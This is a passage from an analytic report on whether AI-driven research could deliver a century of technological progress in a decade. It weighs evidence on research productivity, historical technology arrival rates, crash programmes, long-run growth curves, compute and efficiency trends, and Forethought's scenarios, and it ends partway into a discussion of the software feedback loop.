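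Ando and colleagues also argue that if research productivity inside firms really fell by 8% to 10% a year, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets, yet spending has kept growing. This argument is not very strong, because a firm can sensibly spend more on research that has become harder if success has also become more valuable. Bloom and colleagues point out that demand for better chips has grown so fast that chip makers find it worth paying for 18 times as much research for each doubling.

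Private returns also don't measure technological progress. A phone maker whose new model is 5% better than its rival's could win all the rival's customers, even though they get a phone that is only 5% better. If this happens more often, research can become twice as profitable without technology advancing any faster. The study also uses revenue, so a firm that uses its research to charge higher prices can look more productive than it is.

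Ando and colleagues conclude, in a July 2025 version of their paper, that obsolescence reduces what research contributes to productivity growth. But knowledge that loses its value to one firm can still be useful to others. People who switched from VisiCalc to Lotus, for example, got a better spreadsheet. Obsolescence holds technology back only if rivals repeat one another's work, or if firms give up on research because they expect to lose the benefit.

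### Whether markets are to blame

The Asterisk essay blames markets. In its hypothetical example, seed companies keep breeding better varieties, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or don't want the risk. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would count this as a shortage of ideas.

For evidence, the essay cites the economist Ryan Decker and others, who found that the average American firm's productivity has grown about as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who say competition has declined mainly because lagging firms no longer catch up with the leaders. According to the essay, nobody knows why this happened.

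This may well explain some of the recent slowdown in productivity growth, but the whole slowdown accounts for a factor of less than two in the 41-fold fall in research productivity since the 1930s. The remaining factor of 23 arises because research effort multiplied and growth did not rise with it. For markets to explain that as well, they would have had to get steadily worse for most of a century, at just the pace needed to cancel the growth in research. Even if none of the slowdown in TFP growth had anything to do with ideas, β would still be about 4.3/1.5, or 2.9.

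The decline in chip research productivity is also hard to explain this way. Farmers can choose not to plant a new seed, but the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on which company sells the most chips. Drugs, too, are approved before they go on sale. In both cases, progress takes much more research than it used to. Fishing out therefore looks real, although its size is uncertain. Chips, the field with the best evidence for it, also have the smallest β.

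### What follows once AI does the research

If ideas are getting harder to find, research effort has to grow very fast to keep progress fast. Consider what a century in a decade would take. Technology would have to grow by 12.5% a year, ten times the ordinary rate, while a hundred years' worth of discoveries used up the easier ideas. With λ at 0.75, the effort needed in the first year is about 22 times today's, whatever β is. The effort needed by the end depends heavily on β:

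| β | Research effort needed at the end of the decade |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 times today's |
| 1 | 110 times today's |
| 2.4 | 1,200 times today's |

If the problem is how the economy uses ideas, AIs doing research would not fix it. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation, draws this conclusion from work by Fort and colleagues, one of whom works at the group. It argues that even millions of AI geniuses might not bring a productivity boom, because their ideas would meet the same obstacles as everyone else's. Possible obstacles include the slow spread of ideas from leading firms to others, slower growth in the labour supply, which leads to fewer start-ups, and regulation that protects incumbents.

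This explanation is the more hopeful one for the arrival of new technologies, though. If it is right, ideas are easier to find than Bloom and colleagues suppose, so AI systems could invent more even if GDP barely grew. The exception is when the obstacles also slow research. If firms cannot learn from one another's discoveries, for example, each firm's AI systems would have to make the same discoveries again.

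Rivalry could also affect which technologies firms attempt. In Ando and colleagues' model, a higher risk of obsolescence makes research less attractive. AI that let every company overtake its competitors within months would raise that risk. Firms might then favour products they could sell before a rival caught up, and leave governments and charities to pursue projects that could take many years to earn anything, such as brain emulation.

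## How quickly important technologies have arrived in the past

80,000 Hours illustrates a century of progress in a decade by imagining that everything people discovered in the twentieth century, from quantum physics to the internet, had arrived between 1900 and 1910. Figures for research productivity give little idea whether that could happen, because they average over so many technologies. The dates and performance of particular technologies are more direct evidence, though choosing which ones to count takes judgment.

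### Counting major technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it across most of the economy and it makes many other inventions possible. In a 2005 book, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 such technologies since farming began. The table groups 23 of them by approximate date.

| Period | Technologies | Number per century |
|---|---|---|
| 9000 BC–AD 1 | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 0.08 |
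| AD 1–1400 | Water wheel | 0.07 |
| 1400–1800 | Three-masted sailing ship, printing, steam engine, factory system | 1 |
| 1800–1900 | Railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 4 |
| 1900–2000 | Car, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 |

The 24th is nanotechnology, whose importance in 2005 was more predicted than observed. By these figures, major technologies arrived about ninety times as often in the twentieth century as before AD 1.

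The list is partly a matter of taste. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the book that contains the list, the economic historian Mokyr (2006) asks why it includes ships but not the screw, and the wheel but not the pulley. The modern entries also overlap, since cars and aeroplanes use the internal combustion engine, the internet uses computers, and railways and steamships used steam engines. Without the five entries that rely on another, the nineteenth century has two and the twentieth has four.

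Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, defend the list with six criteria, including that the technology has no close substitute. They accept that whether a technology qualifies is a matter of degree, and that some scholars recognise only two or three such technologies since the industrial revolution. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, uses such a short list: steam in the late eighteenth century, electricity in the late nineteenth, and information technology in the late twentieth. These are about a hundred years apart, so the short list shows no acceleration.

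There is also a bias in the other direction, because new technologies start out crude. Bekar and colleagues point out that the computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 but clearly was by 1990. Anyone who draws up a list today will probably miss a technology that is as early in its development as the computer was in 1950.

The economist Paradiso used a 1948 catalogue of inventions to build an index of world technology since 5000 BC. The index moves much like estimates of world output per person, which is mildly reassuring, although both involve a lot of guesswork about the distant past. On any reasonable list of inventions, technology advanced faster in modern times than in ancient times. Whether it sped up further within the past two centuries depends on the list, even though the number of researchers grew enormously.

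### How fast technologies improve each year

Engineers can measure how fast a technology improves without deciding how important it is. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) tracked 28 kinds of technology, using measures of performance such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Each improved roughly exponentially, meaning by about the same percentage every year. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* reports that this percentage ranges from 3% to 65% across fields.

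A technology that must become a hundred times better before it is useful would take 156 years to get there if it improved by 3% a year, and about nine years at 65%. If AI made progress ten times as fast in both cases, the slower technology would still need 16 years.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) extends the comparison to 1,757 fields by inferring their rates from patents. The average is 19% a year, but a few very fast fields raise it, and more than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5%. Pharmaceuticals improve by 7.1% a year, doubling about every ten years. The highest estimate, 228.8%, is unreliable because it lies far outside the range that anyone has measured directly. Still, computing is a poor guide to most other fields.

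Fast fields also account for most economic progress. DeLong, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, estimates that in each thirty-year period since 1870, about a fifth of the world economy became five times as productive while the rest gained around 25%. Average productivity therefore doubled (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2), and one-fifth of the economy supplied four-fifths of the gain. The fast-growing fifth was different each time, though with some overlap.

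These steady percentages hold only within an era. According to CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, an hour's labour in the early 1800s bought about nine times as much light from candles as it had from lamps thousands of years earlier. Even if the whole gain came within two thousand years, it averaged only 0.1% a year, whereas lighting improved rapidly after the early 1800s.

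For AI, it matters whether technologies improve because time passes or because people put in more effort. Many forecasters use an experience curve, in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose the cost falls by 20% with each doubling and production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 20% every two years, and nobody can tell from the data whether the increase in production or the passage of time caused the fall. Solar power is a typical case, since its cost fell by about 15% a year in the 2010s while production grew rapidly.

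Magee and colleagues found that performance improved exponentially even in fields where effort, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Similarly, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* finds that the number of patents in a field explains almost none of the difference in how fast fields improve.

This result suggests that adding researchers to a single field may do little to speed it up. But fields borrow from one another. Medical scanners improve when computer chips and magnets improve, even if nobody files more patents on scanners. So AI that sped up research everywhere might help each field a great deal, while the same effort in a single field would do much less. Patents are a poor measure of research effort, so the result is suggestive at best.

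### From discovery to patent, and from invention to wide use

In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. About 61% of the patents led back to a scientific article, either directly or through other patents. Articles that a patent cited directly were roughly seven years old on average, and articles linked through other patents were older.

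The seven-year gap includes a delay before anyone noticed that a finding was useful, so the work itself took less than seven years. AI that had read every article might remove most of that delay. It would help less where an invention had to wait for a better material or instrument.

New technologies have often taken decades to come into wide use. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to less than twenty years for personal computers. Newer technologies generally spread faster.

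The time people take to adopt a finished technology does not count towards its arrival, but it makes productivity statistics a misleading guide to when the technology arrived. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, when factories reorganised around electric motors. A later version of the paper (David and Wright, 2003) describes a "productivity pause" of about three decades before the surge, so an economist using only those statistics would have dated electricity's arrival a generation too late.

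It can also be hard to say when an invention is finished. Unger (2023), in *Ships, shipping, technological change and global economic growth, 1400-1800*, reports that shipbuilders knew the main components of the three-masted ship by 1400, but that in the Baltic these ships needed larger crews than single-masted ships for more than another hundred years. The first working brain emulation might likewise be far from one that anybody would want to use.

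### Crash programmes

Governments have sometimes put large numbers of people and large sums of money into a single technology. These programmes are the closest historical parallel to a sudden jump in research effort.

The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists soon saw that a chain reaction might be possible. The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The money sped up the work by letting the Army build several kinds of uranium plant at once instead of waiting to learn which process worked best. But the project still had to wait for the bomb material to be made. Physicists learned only in 1944, when the first plutonium from a reactor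 reached the Los Alamos laboratory, that it would go off too early in the bomb they had planned, so they had to develop a harder design.

Penicillin had a slower start. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he could not purify the active substance, and little happened for a decade. A team in Oxford began working on it in 1939, cured infected mice in 1940 and treated a dying policeman in 1941. He improved, then died when the penicillin ran out. American government laboratories and around twenty companies joined, and American production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6,800 billion in 1945. Most of the work went into finding a mould that produced more penicillin and learning to grow it in deep tanks, and each trial had to wait for the mould to grow. Meanwhile, about a thousand chemists tried and failed to make penicillin without mould, which John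 Sheehan managed only in 1957.

The Covid-19 vaccines were faster still. Scientists in China published the genome of the virus in January 2020. Moderna, an American biotechnology company, settled the design of its vaccine two days later, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those two days. In early December, Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. Both companies could draw on at least fifteen years of work on messenger RNA and on research into related viruses. The American government committed more than $10 billion to several vaccines and paid for factories to start production before the trials had produced results. The trials still took most of the year. Pfizer's had about 43,000 volunteers, who needed two doses three weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait for enough of them to catch Covid.

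How fast these programmes seem depends on when one starts counting. Penicillin took about four years from the start of work in Oxford to large-scale production, but about fifteen from Fleming's discovery. By the time major funding arrived in all three cases, scientists already had good reason to think the technology would work.

People also remember these programmes because they succeeded. Physicists have been trying to get power from nuclear fusion since the early 1950s. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel (3.15 megajoules against 2.05), but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Fusion is an imperfect test, because governments never gave it the money its planners asked for.

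That explanation does not apply to cancer. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. An HIV vaccine is perhaps the fairest comparison with Covid vaccines. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years, but forty years later researchers still had none that worked.

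Money and people seem to bring quick results when scientists know roughly what to build, but they help much less when scientists lack some essential understanding. Ending ageing or emulating a brain currently looks more like curing cancer than like building the atomic bomb. AI systems doing research might supply the missing understanding. Past crash programmes are weak evidence about whether they would, because those programmes mostly applied existing science and did not multiply the amount of basic research.

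### Long-run growth

The growth of the world economy is another measure of the pace, and it seems to have sped up after farming began and again with the industrial revolution. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats history as a series of eras, each with a steady growth rate. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Each new era therefore grew more than a hundred times as fast as the last. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, output would double about every two weeks.

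This is a lot to conclude from so few transitions. Another version of Hanson's model fits the data almost as well and gives a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. His preferred version also implies that growth should by now be speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. But world output took about 19 years to double after 2000, longer than the doubling time of roughly 15 years that Hanson gave when he wrote.

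Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses one smooth curve for the whole of history. Without its random shocks and a minor term, the equation is

growth of output = c × output^B

Here c is a constant. Growth is steady if B is zero and speeds up as the economy gets larger if B is above zero. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. After the 19-year doubling, the next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many further doublings would fit into about 41 years.

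Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. This is earlier than the sum above suggests because the fitted curve implies that an economy the size of 2019's should grow by roughly 6.5% a year, when the actual average since 2000 was 3.7%. Roodman knows that output cannot become infinite, and reads the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to less than 1% a year, which is a reason for caution about such forecasts.

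The data are a bigger problem than the curves. Hanson's early output figures, for example, come from population estimates and an assumed relation between population growth and income. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examines an influential 1993 study by Michael Kremer and traces its figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. Garfinkel finds that a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of acceleration.

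The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use, but replies that growth sped up continuously after 1500, when the data are best, and that dividing growth into a few separate eras fits this badly. In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman allows that growth may accelerate in episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He adds that episodes don't rule out another acceleration, as Hanson's forecast shows. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky, who had used the acceleration in his own argument, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

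A mechanism would be better evidence than a curve, and there is a plausible one. For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that a loop of this kind makes growth accelerate if

λ / β + γ > 1

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which output rises when every input that people can keep adding to rises by 1%. They take λ/β to be 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues, so γ has to be above 0.68.

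The same condition applies to a farming economy, where the population could grow but the amount of land was fixed. If land accounted for a third of output, γ was about 0.67, and growth would have been on the borderline of accelerating. This fits with another of Garfinkel's findings, that Kremer's model may no longer predict acceleration if a key number is estimated from recent data.

The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. According to Roodman, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. A rising share of people in research can make up for slower population growth, but only for a time. Productivity growth has been weaker in recent decades, though it is less clear that invention has slowed. Nintil's *No great technological stagnation* collects direct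 measurements of energy technology and finds no slowdown since the 1970s, although some trends are levelling off.

AI could restore the feedback loop, because a richer economy can build more computers and robots even if it does not have more children. γ would then be close to 1, well above the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance that automation becomes widespread this century and is followed by growth of more than 30% a year. Without such a mechanism, two accelerations in roughly 110 centuries would suggest a chance of about 2% per century. The case for a third acceleration therefore depends much more on whether AI can replace people in both laboratories and factories than on the shape of any historical curve.

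## How much research effort AI could add

If AI can do the work of human researchers, the size of the speed-up depends on how many researchers it would be equivalent to. In a March 2025 paper, Forethought estimated the speed-up by multiplying a few growth rates together and putting the product into the idea production function, which gives more than three hundred years of progress in a decade. There is now enough data to check most of the inputs.

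### The current growth rate

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. A single field can grow much faster by hiring from other fields, which the world as a whole cannot do. For example, Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year.

Forethought estimates the growth in AI research effort by multiplying two rates. The computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls tenfold a year. Together, these allow 25 times as many equally able copies each year. If the share of copies doing research stays constant, and twice as many copies do twice as much research, AI research effort also grows 25-fold a year.

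Forethought describes AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, because a yearly rise of 2,400% is 600 times a rise of 4%. Comparing yearly percentages exaggerates the gap. AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so measured by doubling time, AI effort would still grow about 80 times faster.

### Checking the rates against 2026 data

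Recent data support the figure for computing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in Epoch AI's chip data, but its growth will slow towards 2.5-fold if sales keep growing at their present rate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, rose 4.6-fold in a single year, because newer chips are also better at moving data.

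Forethought's efficiency figure looks too high. Its main evidence is that prices fell from the $20 OpenAI charged for a million tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model less than three years later. But prices also fall when sellers accept smaller profits or when chips get cheaper, and Forethought already counts the growth in computing separately.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these effects. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at models that anyone may run, where competition keeps profits low, and divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. *The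 Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of running a model of constant quality fell by 71% a year, or 3.4-fold, up to October 2026, without adjusting for cheaper hardware.

Epoch AI has reported that prices fall much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues think such estimates tend to be too high, partly because they use the price per token, and newer models use many more tokens to answer a question.

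Forethought also gives a reason for a lower figure in a footnote. A model with half as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) costs half as much to run, but developers need a fourfold gain in training to make it as able as the larger model. On that reasoning, the tenfold yearly gain in training would make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run. The footnote also cites a board-game experiment that supports a bigger saving, so this reasoning isn't decisive.

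Efficiency is growing 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year and computing capacity 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold, so the number of equally able AI copies grows roughly 6-fold to 15-fold a year. (This estimate and any calculations below without a cited source are this report's own.) A 25-fold rate is possible only near the top of the published ranges.

Forethought would reply that even 25 is a minimum, because developers can use better training to make models smarter instead of cheaper. That is a fair point, since developers mostly do this. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best models also rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as each level of ability got cheaper. The first AI that matches a good researcher may therefore be expensive, and there may be few copies of it at first.

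### The decade after parity

Forethought gives two scenarios for the ten years after human parity in research. The table shows how much each factor grows per year.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train models | no growth | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing used to run models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort (the product) | 5-fold | 25-fold |
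| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from getting larger, and the other two factors grow somewhat more slowly than they do now. The aggressive case also assumes a software feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI.

Given the measured rates, fivefold growth looks like a modest slowdown from the present, but it is harder to believe that it would last ten years. In the conservative case, the computing used to run models doubles every year, which multiplies it by about a thousand over the decade. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, or 54 times more after a decade, so spending would have to rise about 19-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is already approaching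 $1 trillion a year. By the end of the decade, the conservative case would therefore need about $19 trillion a year, and the aggressive case around $180 trillion, which is more than the whole world now produces. AI might make the economy much larger or chips much cheaper, but without some such change the aggressive case would be unaffordable.

Efficiency gains could also reach a limit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that below some size, a model is probably too small to be a capable agent, however it is trained. It adds that tests may overstate the abilities of small models that learned by imitating large ones. A 2.5-fold gain every year for a decade would make models about 10,000 times cheaper to run, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

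### The century-in-a-decade calculation

Forethought first calculates how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade, using its usual λ of 0.75, β of 2.4 and ordinary growth of 1.25% a year. Effort would have to jump at once by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year. Ten years of that growth would multiply effort by another 29, bringing it to about 620 times its original level.

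The printed formula for this step contains a slip. It reads

10^(1/λ) × (1 + λ × g_S / β)^10

where g_S is the growth rate of research effort. But λ × g_S / β is the growth rate of *technology*, which is 12.5% here, and the formula as printed gives only 70. The figure of 620 comes from using g_S itself, the 40% growth in researchers, which is what the argument requires.

A smaller problem is that the 40% is a continuous rate, like the other rates in the steady-state formula, so it compounds to 49% over a full year. Correcting for this gives an answer of about 1,200, as in the earlier table of research effort needed at different values of β.

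There is no need to assume a sudden jump, because the idea production function has an exact solution, which Tadepalli also uses:

A(T)^β = A(0)^β + β × α × ∫ S^λ dt

The integral adds up all the research done between the start and year T, after accounting for the stepping-on-toes effect. If A and S both start at 1, then α is 0.0125 and β × α is 2.4 × 0.0125, or 0.03.

In the conservative case S is 5^t, and its integral over ten years is about 144,700. Multiplying by 0.03 and adding 1 gives 4,343. Raising that to the power 1/2.4 gives about 33, so technology is about 33 times as advanced as at the start. Dividing the natural logarithm of 33 by 0.0125 gives about 280 years of ordinary progress.

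Forethought reports a 50-fold rise in TFP, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress. If parity first doubles total effort, and total effort then grows fivefold a year, the exact answer is 41-fold, or 297 years. The difference probably comes from Forethought's numerical method, since a calculation in yearly steps that credits each year with the effort reached at its end gives 49-fold. The published figure is therefore a little high, but the conclusion still holds. In the conservative case, the first century of progress takes only about five and a half years.

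At 4% a year, human research effort would take about 400 years to grow ten-million-fold. AI would produce the same growth in ten years. Because technology lags behind effort, it would advance by about 280 years' worth of progress in that decade, rather than the full 400.

The exact solution requires more research effort to fit a century of progress into a decade. If effort grows at a steady rate from today's level, it has to reach about 2,700 times that level, growing 2.2-fold a year. If parity doubles effort first, it then has to grow about 1,200-fold from the doubled level, or roughly twofold a year. Forethought also gets about one doubling a year, and rounds the total growth to between 600-fold and 1,000-fold.

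Forethought then allows for the drag from experiments and equipment by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold. Its own formula, with equipment held fixed and solved exactly, needs about 80,000-fold growth in thinking. The conservative case provides ten million. (At one point the paper says ten billion, but this does not match its table.)

### How much depends on λ and β

The next table repeats the calculation with other values. Technology starts out growing at 1.25% a year in every row, and research effort grows fivefold a year from today's amount.

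| λ | β | Rise in TFP over the decade | Ordinary progress | Growth in effort needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.9-fold | 86 years | 32 million-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15-fold | 218 years | 27,000-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 33-fold | 280 years | 2,700-fold |
| 1 | 3.2 | 48-fold | 310 years | 910-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 600-fold | 510 years | 530-fold |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 6.6-fold | 150 years | 105,000-fold |

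The first four rows use the ratio of λ to β that fits the past. The rows with a β of 1.2 or 4.8 change only β, the fishing-out parameter, and fit the past less well.

Severe crowding threatens the forecast more than fishing out does. If fishing out were twice as strong as Forethought assumes, the decade would still bring 150 years of progress. With a λ of 0.25, however, even a ten-million-fold increase in effort would bring less than a century of progress. Such a low value would be surprising for ordinary growth in research, but nobody has seen research effort grow fivefold a year. Forethought also tries a logarithmic variant, in which extra researchers help less and less, and acknowledges that the case is then no longer clear.

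### Whether copies count as researchers

The calculation treats every new copy of an AI system as more research effort, but the number of copies is a poor measure of that effort today. Epoch AI estimates that the world's most advanced Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. At 35 tokens a second each, even the low figure is enough for about 14 million copies working at once, day and night. The world has roughly ten million human researchers, yet AI's research effort was nowhere near equal to theirs.

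The copies were not good enough, and better models have not fully closed the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the organisation gave six models some of its own staff's tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. Progress is quicker in some fields. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

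Tadepalli objects to the equation itself because it treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

An example from Forethought makes the same point, although Forethought uses it to argue that smarter models are worth more than extra copies. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat "the world" in a game where tens of thousands of people analysed the position and voted on each move, with suggestions from four world-class players. Similarly, a million mediocre AI researchers may not achieve as much as one good one.

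Counting the hours of work that AI saves can mislead just as badly. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. Forethought estimates that laboratory methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to match one year of its output. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 15 years' work for every researcher in the world. Nobody thinks AlphaFold moved science forward 15 years. No laboratory would have spent the money to study most of those proteins.

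Forethought's definition of parity partly answers this objection. Weak copies count for little towards parity, and once AI can do almost all the thinking in research, another copy would be much like another human researcher. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against early parity than against rapid growth afterwards.

In Tadepalli's model of AI research, every task is essential, so even a small share of tasks that only people can do limits total research effort. With the value that Tadepalli uses for how well one task can replace another, unlimited AI copies that could do 90% of the tasks would raise research effort at most about 370-fold. A ten-million-fold rise would require AI to do about 99.8% of them. If the same held for research in general, the conservative case would require AI to take over nearly all research tasks, including work other than thinking.

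### The share of computing that goes to research

Forethought assumes only that "some significant fraction" of AI will do research, not that most will. Its growth estimate depends on that fraction staying roughly constant.

The fraction of computing that runs AI systems doing research seems to be small. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and its own research and development. But the second half includes training new models and running experiments on them, so only some of it ran AI systems doing the work of researchers. That research was also about AI rather than fields such as ageing or molecular machines.

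Research will compete with other uses of AI for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates, from imperfect evidence, that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to supply them. A company that can sell an AI copy's time to a bank has little reason to use it for brain emulation research unless someone pays as much for that.

The share of computing capacity that goes to research could also rise. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace it would grow 4,000-fold in a year. Capacity cannot grow nearly that fast, so most of the increase has to come from giving research a larger share. Growth this fast will stop when there is little capacity left to take from other uses.

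Changing the share of AI that works on research has a fairly small effect on progress over a decade. If competition cut that share to a tenth of its starting level over the ten years, the conservative case would still give about 230 years of progress instead of 280. A small share mostly delays parity, the point at which AI's research effort matches that of human researchers.

### TFP far outside experience

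The values of λ and β come from a period in which American research effort rose 23-fold. In the conservative case, effort exceeds that increase in just under two years, after only about seven years' worth of progress at the ordinary rate. Nearly all of the 280 years of progress therefore depend on extrapolating beyond the observed range.

The projections look strange by the end of the decade. The conservative case's 33-fold rise in TFP is close to the increase in American output per person from just before the Revolution to 1997, and much of that increase came from more machinery and buildings instead of better technology. TFP would by then be growing by 65% a year. In the aggressive case, it would rise about 3,800-fold. With Ekerdt and Wu's correction for the falling ability of researchers, which changes β to 0.93 and λ to 1, even the conservative case gives a 200,000-fold rise. Their figures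 and Forethought's are both reasonable readings of the past century, and the difference between them hardly matters for ordinary growth, but here it changes the result by a factor of several thousand.

TFP might also stop tracking technology. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote to its paper that averaging progress across fields does not give TFP directly, because a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive, as farming has. Suppose half of an economy's work goes into things that AI makes a thousand times easier to produce, and half into things that do not improve. If people want both in the same proportions as before, nearly all the work ends up in the half that has not improved, and TFP only doubles.

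TFP could therefore rise far less than 33-fold even if inventions arrived as fast as Forethought expects. The "280 years" is better read as a claim about how many new ideas researchers would find than as a forecast of economic growth. Even then, it assumes that the next two or three centuries' worth of ideas will get harder to find at the same rate as the last century's. The difficulty might rise much faster in fields that approach physical limits, or more slowly if AI opens up unexplored fields.

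## When research improves the AI that does the research

In Forethought's aggressive case, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. This assumes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better software then does more or better AI research on the same computers. Software here means everything about an AI system except its hardware, including the network design, the training method, the data and the tools it can use. If the loop were strong enough, each improvement would take less time than the last, even without new chips. A weaker loop would speed up progress when AI took over the research, but the effect would then fade.

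### The threshold

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates both outcomes with a toy model. At first, one AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two systems. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four systems write in four and a half months. The number of systems doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples, so progress slows.

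If each doubling requires only 50% more papers than the last, the second doubling requires three papers and takes a month and a half. The third takes a little over a month, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Forethought describes the difference with a number, r, which measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times software performance doubles each time cumulative research (all the research done so far) doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because doubling cumulative research then more than doubles performance.

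The formula for the speed of the loop follows from this definition. To double performance once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it:

time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before if r is 0.7, and 15% less time if r is 1.3. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

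| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
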